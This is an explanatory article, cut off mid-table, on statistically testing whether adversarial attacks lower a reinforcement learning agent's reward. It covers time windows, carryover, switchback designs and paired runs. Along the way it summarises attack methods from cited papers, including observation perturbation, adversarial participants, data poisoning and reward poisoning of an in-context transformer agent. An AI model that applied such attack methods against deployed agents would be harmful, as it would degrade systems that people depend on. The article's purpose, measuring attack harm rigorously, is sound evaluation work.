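# Testing whether an attack lowers a reinforcement learning agent's average reward

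## Rewards, attacks and hypothesis tests

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn it reward. An attacker can reduce this reward, for example by feeding the agent false sensor readings. Rewards also vary by chance between runs without an attack, so working out whether an attack caused a loss is a statistical problem.

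Suppose an engineer builds a controller that earns reward at every time step for holding a building near its target temperature. She trains it eight times from different random starting points, which gives her eight agents. They average 0.90 reward per step without an attack and 0.79 with an attack on their sensors. She wants to know whether the attack did harm.

The reward drop, meaning average reward without the attack minus average reward with it, is 0.11. The two averages don't show how much this drop would vary if the experiment were repeated. It would vary because the weather differs between runs, the agents may pick some actions at random, and each of the eight agents learned a slightly different policy. If every agent lost between 0.05 and 0.17, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But if three agents did better under attack and one did far worse, most of the 0.11 could come from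 that one agent's bad run.

Results can vary widely between training seeds (the numbers that fix the randomness of training). In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), agents trained with the same method from three seeds succeeded in 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% of cases in their worst attacked setting, a range of almost twelve percentage points.

### Agents, rewards and averages

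An agent acts in an environment, which is everything outside the agent that determines what happens next. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward. It chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action given what the agent observes. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities.

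An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, such as a lost game or a time limit. The return here is the plain sum of the rewards over an episode, without the discounting that training algorithms often use to give later rewards less weight. The average reward is the sum of the rewards in a time window divided by the number of time steps in it. An episode of 200 steps with a return of 180 has an average reward of 0.90.

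An attack can lower an agent's return without lowering its average reward. If a walking robot earns 0.90 per step and an attack makes it fall over at step 100 instead of step 200, its return halves while its average reward up to the fall stays at 0.90. The terms also vary between papers. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "average cumulative reward" for an average over 50 test trajectories, which is a mean return, not a reward per step.

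Some tasks have no episodes. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) distinguishes episodic tasks, where the environment resets to an initial state and rewards beyond the reset do not matter, from continuing tasks, where the interaction goes on and every reward counts. Its examples of continuing tasks include inventory management and content recommendation. The building controller's task is also continuing. A continuing task has no return as defined above, so the natural measure is average reward over a stated window. Wan and colleagues plot it over the past 10,000 steps.

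### The attacks, and whether the victim is still learning

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. For the statistics, the target matters less than whether the victim agent (the one whose reward the experimenter measures) is fixed or still learning when attacked, because this determines what the experimenter can repeat and what resources that takes.

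An attacker can perturb what a trained agent observes at test time without changing the true state of the environment. A standard method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), shifts every input by a small amount in the direction that most increases the network's error. Because the agent is no longer learning, the experimenter can run the same agent many times with and without the attack. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, did this over 100 episodes with agents trained on battle scenarios in the video game StarCraft II. Even small perturbations greatly reduced most agents' rewards, but at those strengths the rewards varied widely between episodes. The attack seemed to fail on one agent, which had not learned its task well.

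**Adversarial participants.** The attacker controls another participant in the environment and trains it by reinforcement learning to lower the victim's reward. The victim usually stays fixed during this training. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a policy for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked earned a reward of 240 when paired with itself and 4.6 when paired with an adversary trained against it. Both the games and the adversary's training need to be repeated, because an adversary trained from another seed might be weaker or stronger.

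The same paper contains a warning against judging harm directly from the reward. In a coin-collecting game, every victim scored zero against a simple kind of adversary, because the adversary sabotaged the game by collecting no coins. A drop that large would pass any significance test but reveal almost nothing about the victim's weaknesses.

In **poisoned training**, the attacker corrupts the data or rewards from which the victim learns, and the harm appears when the trained agent is used. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alters a stored dataset, then measures the return that agents trained on it earn in a clean environment. Because the poison acts during training, the same trained agent cannot be run with and without it. Each independent repetition requires training again, which takes far more computation than running another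 episode.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) describes an attack on a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. The transformer's weights do not change at test time, but it keeps learning because it bases each action on a record of its past actions and rewards. An attacker can therefore mislead it by falsifying some of the rewards in that record, without touching its training. Each repetition of the experiment has to start from an empty record, or the earlier attack will affect the result. The experimenter also has to score the agent on the true rewards, not the falsified ones, as Sasnauskas and colleagues do in defining the attacker's goal.

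### The vocabulary of a test

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis. For the engineer's eight controllers, the null is that the attack makes no difference on average, meaning that the expected reward drop is zero over all the agents she could have trained and all the runs she could have done. The alternative hypothesis is what she would believe if she rejected the null. It can be one-sided, that the expected drop is above zero and so the attack does harm, or two-sided, that the expected drop differs from zero in either direction.

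How surprising a drop of 0.11 would be under the null depends on how much the eight individual drops differ from one another. The standard deviation measures that spread. Dividing it by the square root of the number of independent drops gives the standard error, which measures how far the average drop would typically stray from its expected value if the engineer repeated the experiment. Take two possible spreads:

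| Standard deviation of the eight drops | Standard error | Two-sided p-value | One-sided p-value | 95% confidence interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 0.053 | 0.077 | 0.038 | −0.02 to 0.24 |

The averages are 0.90 and 0.79 in both rows, a drop of 0.11. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The values in the table come from Student's t-test, which divides the drop by its standard error (0.11 / 0.018 is about 6, and 0.11 / 0.053 about 2) and compares the ratio with what chance would produce. The confidence interval is the drop plus or minus a multiple of the standard error, which is 2.36 for eight observations at the 95% level. If the test's assumptions hold, 95% of such intervals would contain the true drop over many repetitions of the experiment.

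Researchers commonly call a result significant when the p-value falls below 0.05. This threshold sets the false positive rate. If the attack has no effect, a two-sided test at 0.05 will still find a significant difference in 5% of experiments, and in half of those the attack will appear to lower the reward. In the second row, the result is significant under the one-sided alternative (p = 0.038) but not under the two-sided one (p = 0.077). In a case like this, an experimenter who chooses the alternative after seeing the data can choose whether the result is significant.

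Some attacks may help the agent they target, and a one-sided test for harm would not distinguish that result from no effect. In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024) attacked trained agents in a network-hacking game by falsifying one item of the observation at a single time step, then counted how many enemy nodes survived to the end. Attacks in the middle of an episode left more enemy nodes standing, as the attacker wanted. Attacks at the first two time steps seemed to leave fewer, which helped the agent.

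A test's power is how often it detects a real drop of a given size. If the true drop is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.15, a two-sided t-test at 0.05 on eight agents detects the drop about 43% of the time. The engineer would therefore miss an attack that lowers her agents' reward by an eighth more than half the time. Testing sixteen agents would raise the power to about 78%.

### What attack papers report

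In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare ways of perturbing observations. They report a mean and a spread for each attack in their tables, and in the text they call the spreads standard deviations. In the Atari game Breakout, a DQN agent scored 355.83 ± 0.89 without an attack and 34.30 ± 3.78 under FGSM, over 10 evaluation runs. If the spreads are standard deviations, the drop of about 320 points is more than 250 times its standard error, so a formal test of whether this agent lost reward is unnecessary.

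Another of their tables covers agents in the game Pong that had undergone adversarial training, a defence in which the agent practises against attacks. One of these agents, trained with the algorithm A3C, scored 20.10 ± 0.40 unattacked and 19.98 ± 1.47 under an attack called S-T, which adds perturbations only at the moments it rates as critical. With ten runs on each side, the standard error of this 0.12 drop would be about 0.48, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large most of the time. He and colleagues write that S-T and two other attacks fail to reduce performance "significantly" here. That is a fair reading, but the table gives no p-values, so readers have to do the calculation themselves.

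That calculation requires a measure of spread and the number of runs. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which the attacker trains a third party that is neither the victim's ally nor its opponent, lists one win rate with the attack and one without for each scenario. With the attack, the win rate falls from 1.0 to 0.04 on one StarCraft II map and from 0.72 to 0.28 at a simulated road intersection. The first drop would be convincing with almost any reasonable number of games. The second would be convincing with a hundred games in each condition but weak with ten, and the table of win rates does not include the number of games.

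Papers count different things as repetitions. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation* averages returns over 5 random seeds, while *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage* averages over 50 test trajectories. Many trajectories from one poisoned agent show precisely how that agent behaves, but not what repeating the poisoned training would produce, so 50 trajectories are not necessarily better than 5 seeds.

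*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) does use a formal test. Its attacker feeds false travel times to a navigation app to lengthen journeys, and a defender tries to detect the false data. After training, the researchers collected 64 episode rewards and ran permutation tests. A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the labels that mark which condition each episode came from, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. The trained attack lengthened total travel time by 19%, 11% and 22% more than the best rival attack on three road networks, with a p-value of 0.0002. The paper reports the same p-value for its defence results, where the margins range from 4% to 34%. Identical values for such different margins suggest that 0.0002 is the smallest p-value the procedure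 can produce. Under a common convention, that is the minimum for a two-sided test with 9,999 random shuffles.

These tests compare attacks with each other and defences with each other. The paper shows travel times without an attack, but gives no p-value for the difference between attacked and unattacked traffic, which is the comparison the engineer with her eight controllers needs. The researchers also left the random seeds at their software defaults because they considered their algorithm not very sensitive to them. The 64 episodes therefore measure chance variation in traffic under policies already trained, and the p-value does not cover the variation that retraining would add.

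## Which time window to compare

The engineer averaged reward over some span of time to get 0.90 and 0.79 per step, and a different span could have given a different drop. Suppose an attacker falsified her sensors for one hour of a simulated week. The drop might be large over that hour and close to zero over the week. Both figures would be correct, so which one she should use depends on whether she wants to know the effect during the attack or over the whole week.

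### Matched windows

Let r(t) be the reward at time step t. The average reward from step a to step b is

A(a, b) = [r(a) + r(a + 1) + … + r(b)] / (b − a + 1),

where b − a + 1 is the number of steps in the window. With A₀ for the average in an unattacked run and A₁ for the average in an attacked run, the reward drop is

D(a, b) = A₀(a, b) − A₁(a, b).

The windows match if one rule fixes a and b for both runs and the rule doesn't depend on what the attack did. For example, the rule can be "steps 401 to 450", but not "from the start until the robot falls", because the attack can change when the robot falls.

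Multiplying D by the number of steps gives the total reward lost in the window. Losses from separate windows add up to the loss over the whole run. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) splits the return in a similar way. Its attacker alters the agent's actions from step t to step t + H, within a budget, to minimise the rewards during those steps plus the rewards from step t + H + 1 to the end. The attacker changes no actions after step t + H, but the later rewards still depend on the attack because the agent continues from the state the attack left it in.

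The choice of window depends on which of four kinds of harm the experimenter wants to measure. For harm during the attack, the window should cover only the attacked steps. For harm over the whole episode, it should run from the first step to the time limit. For lasting harm, it has to start after the attack stops. For harm at a stage of training, a and b count training steps, and the experimenter compares a poisoned learner with a clean one after the same amount of training.

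A single term can cover more than one time window. Broda-Milian (2024), in *The ART of CityLearn*, attacks agents that manage energy storage in simulated buildings. Depending on the attacker's goal, the thesis defines "adversarial regret" as either the percentage of time spent in an adversarial state during an attack or the total reward lost over the whole test. These two measures cover different windows, so they can't be compared.

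The stage of training can matter as much as the window within an episode. Suppose a clean learner earns 0.70 per step after 500,000 training steps and 0.90 after a million, while a poisoned learner earns 0.40 and 0.88. The drop is 0.30 halfway through and 0.02 at the end. The poison slows learning but barely lowers the final reward, so reporting only one of the two drops would be misleading.

Other poisoning attacks take time to work. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), the attacker falsifies rewards to teach the victim a policy the attacker has chosen. In environments the paper's theory classes as attackable, the attacker needed smaller falsifications in later episodes, as the victim's policy moved closer to the target. A window over the early episodes would therefore include much of the falsification but probably less of the harm.

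### Runs that end early

Take the walking robot again, now earning 1 per step for 1,000 steps. Under attack, it falls at step 300 and the episode ends. The reward drop depends on how the experimenter treats the 700 missing steps:

| Steps averaged | Unattacked run | Attacked run | Reward drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps each run survived | 1,000 / 1,000 = 1 | 300 / 300 = 1 | 0 |
| The first 300 steps of both runs | 300 / 300 = 1 | 300 / 300 = 1 | 0 |
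| All 1,000 steps, with zeros after the fall | 1,000 / 1,000 = 1 | 300 / 1,000 = 0.3 | 0.7 |

Cutting both runs to 300 steps makes the windows equal in length but doesn't solve the problem, because the attack determined the cutoff. The full window ends at the time limit, which the attack can't change.

Automatic restarts can hide the same loss. If the software puts the robot back on its feet after every fall, a window of 1,000 steps will contain several short episodes with a reward of 1 at every step, and the drop in average reward will again be 0. The experimenter should either stop the run at the first fall or subtract a penalty from the reward for each restart.

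Very short attacks can end an episode. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) significantly reduced rewards in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, by attacking one step for the one-legged Hopper, two for InvertedPendulum, three for Walker2d and five for HalfCheetah. At about 4 milliseconds per step, five steps take 20 milliseconds. In the usual versions of these tasks, an episode ends when the Hopper or the Walker falls or the pendulum tips over, while HalfCheetah runs to its time limit. In the three tasks that can end early, much of the lost reward therefore probably comes from steps the agent never reached.

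When rewards are negative, filling the missing steps with zeros can make an attack look helpful. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −0.5 per step for energy use, so its unattacked return over 1,000 steps is −500. If an attack makes it crash at step 300, its return is −150. With zeros after the crash, the average reward over 1,000 steps is −0.50 without the attack and −0.15 with it. The reward drop is therefore −0.35, an apparent improvement.

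The experimenter can fix this by subtracting a penalty for every step after a crash. With a penalty of 1 per step, the attacked return becomes −150 − 700 = −850, and the drop in average reward is 0.35. The attack lowers average reward only if the penalty is above 0.5, and below that it raises it, so she has to decide how bad a crash is before she sees the data. It also helps to report the time of failure separately, since it doesn't depend on the penalty.

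Counting each step after an episode ends as zero reward is the right choice when an early ending means success. For example, an agent that receives −1 per step until it leaves a maze should receive 0 afterwards. If it normally gets out at step 200 and an attack delays it until step 500, its average reward over 1,000 steps falls from −0.2 to −0.5. The average over only the steps before the exit is −1 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the delay.

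### Short attacks in long episodes

Averaging reward over a long window can hide the effect of a brief attack. Suppose an attack lowers reward by 0.4 per step for 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode and has no effect afterwards. The agent loses 50 × 0.4 = 20 units of reward, so its average over the episode falls by 20 / 1,000 = 0.02 per step.

The drop is easier to detect when its effect size is larger. Here, the effect size is the drop divided by the standard deviation of the window average across runs. The last column of the table below gives the number of runs needed in each condition for 80% power, using an unpaired two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level.

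| Window | Reward drop | Standard deviation between runs | Effect size | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 attacked steps | 0.40 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 6 |
| The 1,000-step episode | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | about 390 |

The larger number comes from a standard approximation, 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect size)², or about 15.7 / 0.04. (At an effect size of 2.0 the approximation gives about four, which is too few for a t-test.)

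A longer window averages out some noise, so the standard deviation is smaller for the episode, but not by enough to offset the dilution. Even if rewards at different steps were independent, the standard deviation would shrink only to 0.2 × √(50 / 1,000) = 0.045. The effect size would then be 0.45, and the test would need about 80 runs per condition. Rewards in one run are usually correlated, which leaves more noise in the long average.

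The short window isn't right for every purpose, though. An operator who pays for a whole week of heating may care about the 0.02. And if most of the harm comes after the attack stops, the 50-step window will miss it.

### Attacks at chosen moments

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) examines how rarely an attacker can act and still do full damage. Huang and others had perturbed every observation in an episode. Lin and colleagues noted that this is wasteful in Pong, because a perturbation does nothing while the ball is far from the paddle but can make the agent miss when the ball is close.

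The strategically timed attack assigns each step a switch, 1 for attack and 0 for no attack. Ideally, the attacker would find the switches and perturbations that minimise the expected return while keeping the number of attacked steps under a limit. That problem is too hard to solve directly, so the attacker instead compares the probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions at each step. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the choice of action probably matters, and the attacker perturbs the observation to push the agent towards its least likely action.

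They tested this on agents trained with DQN and A3C in five Atari games. They varied the threshold and plotted the accumulated reward against the share of steps attacked. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the accumulated reward as much as attacking all of them.

Total reward over the episode was a sensible measure here because the attacked steps alone would have made a poor window. The attacker chooses moments when a mistake would lose a lot of reward, so those steps differ from the rest even before any perturbation. The agent also loses the point some steps after it misses the ball. And once it misses a ball, the attacked and unattacked games diverge, so step 500 of one no longer corresponds to step 500 of the other.

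*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead counts attacked steps within one life of the game. The strategically timed attack needed six steps in Pong and five in Breakout to break down the agent, while the paper's own trained attacker needed three. These counts don't conflict with the 25%, which is a share of a whole episode.

Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that a real attacker often can't attack at arbitrary, scattered moments. Their attack, SequΛ, perturbs observations only during a few consecutive steps. In MuJoCo robot simulations, it drastically reduced performance and was as effective as attacks spread over separate moments. They also found situations where attacks at scattered key moments didn't do enough damage. A consecutive attack has one start and one end, which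 makes it easier to measure the harm during the attack separately from the harm after it.

### Carryover

Carryover is the effect of an attack on rewards earned after the attack has stopped. It is common in reinforcement learning because each action changes the state in which the agent acts next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that adversarial perturbations compound along an agent's trajectory, unlike in supervised learning, where a model handles each input separately. Some recent methods, described by He and colleagues, exploit this by using future rewards to decide how to perturb the current observation. A time window that ends with the attack could miss much of the harm these methods aim for.

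Carryover causes the most trouble when the experimenter has only one run. Suppose the engineer attacks a real building, which she can't rewind, and switches the attack on and off every 50 steps. Reward would settle at 0.90 with the attack always off and at 0.50 with it always on, so a sustained attack lowers reward by 0.40 per step. After each switch, the building takes 20 steps to warm up or cool down to its new level, and reward averages 0.70 during those steps.

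- Attack off: (20 × 0.70 + 30 × 0.90) / 50 = 0.82
- Attack on: (20 × 0.70 + 30 × 0.50) / 50 = 0.58

The measured drop in average reward is 0.24 instead of 0.40 because the effects of each condition persist after a switch. Lingering harm from the attack lowers the average with the attack off, and lingering benefit from the attack-free period raises the average with it on. If the experimenter discards the first 20 steps after every switch, the measured drop is the full 0.40.

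Permanent harm is a bigger problem for this comparison. If a walking robot falls in the first attacked block and stays down, it earns no reward in any later block, whether the attack is on or off. The later blocks then show no difference between the two conditions, even though the attack caused the loss of reward in all of them.

Comparing rewards before and after the attack starts can also count the effect of a change in the weather as harm from the attack. Comparing rewards during the attack with rewards after it treats any lasting harm as normal performance. If reward falls to 0.50 during the attack and never recovers, that comparison gives a drop of zero.

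### Switchback experiments

A switchback is an experiment that repeatedly turns a treatment on and off for a whole system. In the 1930s and 1940s, researchers used switchbacks to study how diet affects milk yield, alternating each cow's diet. Ride-sharing companies now use them to compare ways of assigning drivers to passengers, because two assignment rules running at once in one city would interfere with each other.

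Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, work out how much carryover reduces the accuracy of such an experiment. They want to estimate the average difference in outcome between keeping the treatment on throughout and keeping it off, under the conditions that held during the experiment. They divide T time steps into blocks of length l, toss a coin for each block to decide whether the treatment is on, and compare the average outcomes with the treatment on and off.

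Their main assumption is geometric mixing. Suppose two copies of the system start in different states but then receive the same treatment under the same outside conditions. At every step, the difference between the probability distributions of their states must shrink to at most exp(−1/t_mix) times its previous value, where t_mix is the mixing time. With a mixing time of 20 steps, at most 37% of the initial difference remains after 20 steps, 5% after 60 and 1% after 92. Outside conditions such as weather may change in any way.

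If the experimenter discards no steps, longer blocks reduce the bias from carryover, because a smaller share of each block lies near a switch. But they also leave fewer blocks, which increases the chance variation. For block length l and experiment length T, the bias is proportional to 1/l and the variance to l/T, so the mean squared error behaves like 1/l² + l/T. This is smallest when l is proportional to the cube root of T. The typical error then shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), so halving it requires an experiment eight times as long. Hu and Wager prove that no choice of block length and discarded steps can guarantee a faster rate for this simple estimator.

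A burn-in period is the first b steps of each block, which the experimenter discards. The remaining bias shrinks in proportion to exp(−b/t_mix). Hu and Wager set b to half the mixing time multiplied by the natural logarithm of T, and make each block only slightly longer than b. For T = 20,000 and a mixing time of 20, b is about 99 steps. With these choices, the typical error shrinks in proportion to √(log T / T), so halving it requires an experiment a little more than four times as long.

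This faster rate holds only if the treatment has much the same effect in the discarded steps as in the rest. An attack might do most of its damage at certain times of day, and the discarded steps might contain more of those times. If the difference is large, the experimenter can either accept the average effect over the remaining steps as her target or use Hu and Wager's bias-corrected estimator. Because treatments are assigned by coin toss, about half the blocks have the same treatment as the block before, so their early steps are usable. The estimator gives those steps about twice the usual weight, to stand in for the early steps it discards. It reaches the faster rate for the effect over the whole period.

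Their simulations computed 95% confidence intervals in 1,000 repetitions of an artificial system that mixes slowly, with T = 20,000 and blocks of 200. Without burn-in, none of the intervals contained the true effect. With burn-ins of 50 to 150 steps, between 93% and 95% contained the effect over the steps kept. The bias-corrected intervals contained the effect over the whole period about 93% of the time.

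They also used a ride-sharing simulator built on New York taxi records, with 100 blocks of 4,000 seconds, and repeated the experiment 100 times:

| Estimator | Bias | Standard error | Mean squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burn-in | 2.64 | 2.60 | 13.65 | 78% |
| 800-second burn-in | 0.56 | 2.69 | 7.46 | 92% |
| 1,600-second burn-in | 0.16 | 2.88 | 8.26 | 90% |
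| Bias-corrected, 800 seconds | 0.40 | 2.75 | 7.66 | 92% |

Discarding 800 seconds removed most of the bias and hardly increased the standard error. Discarding 1,600 seconds removed more bias but added enough noise to increase the overall error slightly.

### How often to switch

Wen, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* that frequent switching sometimes gives a more precise estimate, although Hu and Wager's results might suggest switching as rarely as practical. Wen, Shi and colleagues compare switching every m steps with alternating whole days in an experiment over many independent days.

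Frequent switching helps when chance errors in the reward are positively correlated over time, for example when one rainy hour tends to follow another. Suppose the errors at two neighbouring steps each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If both steps have the same treatment, their errors add, and the sum has variance 3. If the treatment is on at one step and off at the other, the experimenter subtracts one error from the other, which cancels most of the error they share and leaves a variance of 1.

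The advantage can be large over a long run. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework*, calculate it for errors whose correlation decays geometrically with the time between them. If the correlation between neighbouring half-hours is 0.5 and there is no carryover, alternating by day gives about nine times the variance of alternating by half-hour.

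Wen and colleagues give a lower bound on how much the mean squared error from alternating days exceeds that from switching every m steps. Apart from a small remainder, the bound is a term for the correlation of the errors minus a term for carryover. The carryover term grows with the largest difference the treatment can make to the probabilities of the next state. If the treatment doesn't affect the next state, the carryover term is zero, leaving the correlation term and the small remainder. If the correlation decays geometrically, the benefit of switching shrinks as m grows. At a correlation of 0.5, the benefit under their formula is eight times as large for switching every step as for switching every 24 steps.

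Simulations by Wen and colleagues followed the same pattern. They took 40 days of data from each of two cities where a ride-sharing company had used one policy throughout, and added artificial treatment effects, half direct and half through carryover. Frequent switching worked better than alternating days when the added effect was 0 or 2%, but worse when it was 15%. They therefore recommend checking carryover first, and alternating days unless carryover is weak and the errors are positively correlated, in which case they recommend switching at every step.

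The advice to switch at every step and the advice to use long burn-in periods rest on different assumptions about what the experimenter can observe. Hu and Wager assume that she can't see the system's state, so she has to wait for carryover to fade. Wen and colleagues assume that she records the state and uses it to estimate the delayed effects. An experimenter who only subtracts one average from another should not switch at every step unless she is confident there is no carryover.

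### A test for long-term effects

An ordinary t-test can miss a delayed effect. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated system in which a treatment doesn't affect the current outcome but changes the state, which affects later outcomes. They assigned the treatment by coin toss at each of 500 steps. The t-test detected the effect in 4% of simulations, which is about its false positive rate, while their own test detected it in 73%. In a comparison system with only immediate effects, the t-test detected the effect in 76% of simulations and their test in 98%.

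Their test estimates a value for each treatment, meaning the expected sum of current and future outcomes if that treatment stays on, with later outcomes given less weight. It multiplies the outcome one step ahead by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the outcome two steps ahead by γ², and so on. The value of a state therefore equals the expected outcome now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For each treatment, the test fits a function of the state that satisfies this relation as closely as possible in the data. A treatment that leads to worse states gets a lower value even if the current outcome is unchanged.

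The test then averages the difference between the two values over a chosen distribution of starting states, divides that average by its standard error, and compares the result with a normal distribution. To test an attack, the experimenter would subtract the attacked value from the unattacked one, so that a positive difference means the attack lowered the value.

The discount factor, γ, also sets a time window, gradually reducing the weight of later outcomes instead of cutting them off. Shi and colleagues set γ to 0.6 in their real-data example, with half-hour steps. An outcome two and a half hours ahead then counts for 0.6⁵, or about 8%, as much as the current one, and harm that emerged the next day would have almost no effect on the result. With a discount factor, the test also measures a discounted sum of rewards, which can rank two attacks differently from average reward.

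In that example, a ride-sharing company switched every half-hour between two ways of assigning drivers for two weeks. A t-test on drivers' income gave a p-value of 0.18. Shi and colleagues' test, which allows for repeated checks during the experiment, found a significant increase at the end of day 12. When the company compared the old method with itself in a separate two-week period, the test correctly found no significant difference. Nobody knows the true effect in the real data, so the results on simulated systems are stronger evidence that the test works.

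### Applying these methods to attacks

These three papers come from A/B testing, in which a company compares two versions of a product on live users. Their methods apply to an attack only under certain conditions.

The experimenter has to control when the attack is on. A strategically timed attacker chooses when to act, so the experimenter lacks that control if she treats each perturbation as the treatment. She can regain it by randomly assigning blocks of time in which the attacker may or may not act.

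The system also has to recover from an attack, because Hu and Wager's assumption excludes effects that accumulate or persist. A robot that stays down after a fall violates this assumption. So does a victim that keeps learning from poisoned rewards, since each attacked block would change the agent that enters the next one. An attacker that learns between blocks causes the same problem.

The methods of Shi et al. and Wen et al. also require a record of every part of the state through which past attacks can affect future rewards. For a building, that includes the temperature of the walls as well as the air. If the victim's network has a memory, the record must include the memory's contents.

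Even when all of this holds, a switchback estimates how much a sustained attack lowers average reward, not the effect of a single short burst. An experimenter with a simulator rarely needs a switchback, because she can run separate episodes with and without the attack and reset the system between them, which removes carryover from one run to the next. Wen and colleagues give similar advice for strong carryover, which is to alternate whole independent days. Switchbacks are useful mainly for a physical system that the experimenter can't reset or copy.

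### Fixing the window in advance

If an attack starts at step s and lasts d steps, and the system takes q steps to recover, a good default window runs from step s through step s + d + q − 1. This window includes the attack's lingering effect on reward during recovery and leaves out the steps before the attack, which can only add noise.

The experimenter knows s and d from the attack's design. She can estimate q from a few pilot runs, excluded from the final test, by finding when the average reward with the attack returns to within a small margin of the average without it and stays there. Hu and Wager similarly advise choosing the length of a burn-in period from an earlier experiment, because choosing it from the data under test can invalidate the confidence interval.

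Suppose the 50-step attack from the dilution example starts at step 401, and this time reward stays 0.1 lower for 100 steps after the attack ends. The agent loses 20 units of reward during the attack and 10 afterwards.

| Question | Steps | Reward drop |
|---|---|---|
| Harm during the attack | 401 to 450 | 0.40 |
| Harm after the attack, until recovery | 451 to 550 | 0.10 |
| Harm from onset to recovery (the default) | 401 to 550 | 0.20 |
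| Harm over the whole episode | 1 to 1,000 | 0.03 |

If q is still uncertain after the pilot runs, she should round it up. A window 50 steps too long would lower the default drop from 0.20 to 0.15 and reduce the test's power somewhat, but one that is too short would leave out real harm. If the pilot runs never recover, the window should extend to the time limit. For an attacker that chooses when to act, s is the first step at which it may act, and d extends to the last such step.

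Before the main runs begin, she should write down the window and the reward she will assign to steps after an early ending. She can still report the other rows of the table, but the test should use the window she wrote down, because picking the most favourable one afterwards would raise the false positive rate.

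## Pairing attacked runs with unattacked runs

With the window fixed, the engineer has to decide which unattacked run to compare with each attacked run. She could do eight runs of each kind in unrelated simulated weeks and subtract one average reward from the other. Or she could run each agent through the same week twice, once with the attack and once without, and take the difference in reward within each pair. A cold week or a poorly trained agent then affects both runs in a pair, so most of its effect cancels out.

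Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (Adewunmi and Aickelin, 2013) describes the technique's premise as comparing alternatives under similar conditions, so that any difference comes from the alternatives and not from random fluctuations. The two runs in a pair are correlated because they share a seed, and each pair needs a new seed so that the differences from separate pairs are independent.

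### What two runs can share

A pair of runs can have up to four things in common:

- the trained agent, with the same network weights
- the initial state, such as the building's temperature at the start of the week
- the environment's random draws, such as the weather
- the policy's own random draws, if it picks actions at random

Using the same random numbers to choose actions in both runs prevents many differences unrelated to the attack. Suppose the controller turns the heating on with probability 0.7, and the attack lowers this to 0.6. At each step, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and turns the heating on if the number is below the probability. If both runs use the same number, their actions differ only when it falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which is 10% of the time. With separate numbers, they would differ 46% of the time.

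If the attack happens at test time and the agent is fixed, the engineer can share all four. Poisoned training is harder to pair because the poison produces a different agent. The engineer can start the clean and poisoned learners from the same training seed, which gives them the same initial weights and the same first experiences. But the first falsified reward changes one network slightly, and sooner or later that network picks a different action, after which the two learners collect different data.

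*Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies poisoning of this kind. The attacker can't change the rewards in Pong and Breakout but can delay them by up to eight steps during training. The experiments use a version of the games in which one seed, set at the start of an episode, controls all of the environment's randomness. Even with the same seed, a clean learner and a poisoned one would soon reach different game states because they would make different moves.

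### The variance of a paired difference

The paired difference is the reward drop within one pair of runs, D = A₀ − A₁, where A₁ is again the attacked run's average. If A₀ lies d₀ above its expected value and A₁ lies d₁ above its own, then D lies d₀ − d₁ above the true drop. The square of this is d₀² + d₁² − 2d₀d₁. Averaging over all possible pairs gives

Var(D) = Var(A₀) + Var(A₁) − 2 Cov(A₀, A₁).

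The covariance, Cov(A₀, A₁), is the average of d₀d₁. It equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. It is positive when good luck in one run tends to go with good luck in the other, and zero when the runs are unrelated.

Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10 in both conditions, so each variance is 100. If the correlation between paired returns is 0.8, the variance of their difference is 100 + 100 − 2 × 0.8 × 10 × 10 = 40. Without pairing, it would be 200.

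| Correlation within pairs | Variance of a paired difference | Standard error with 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
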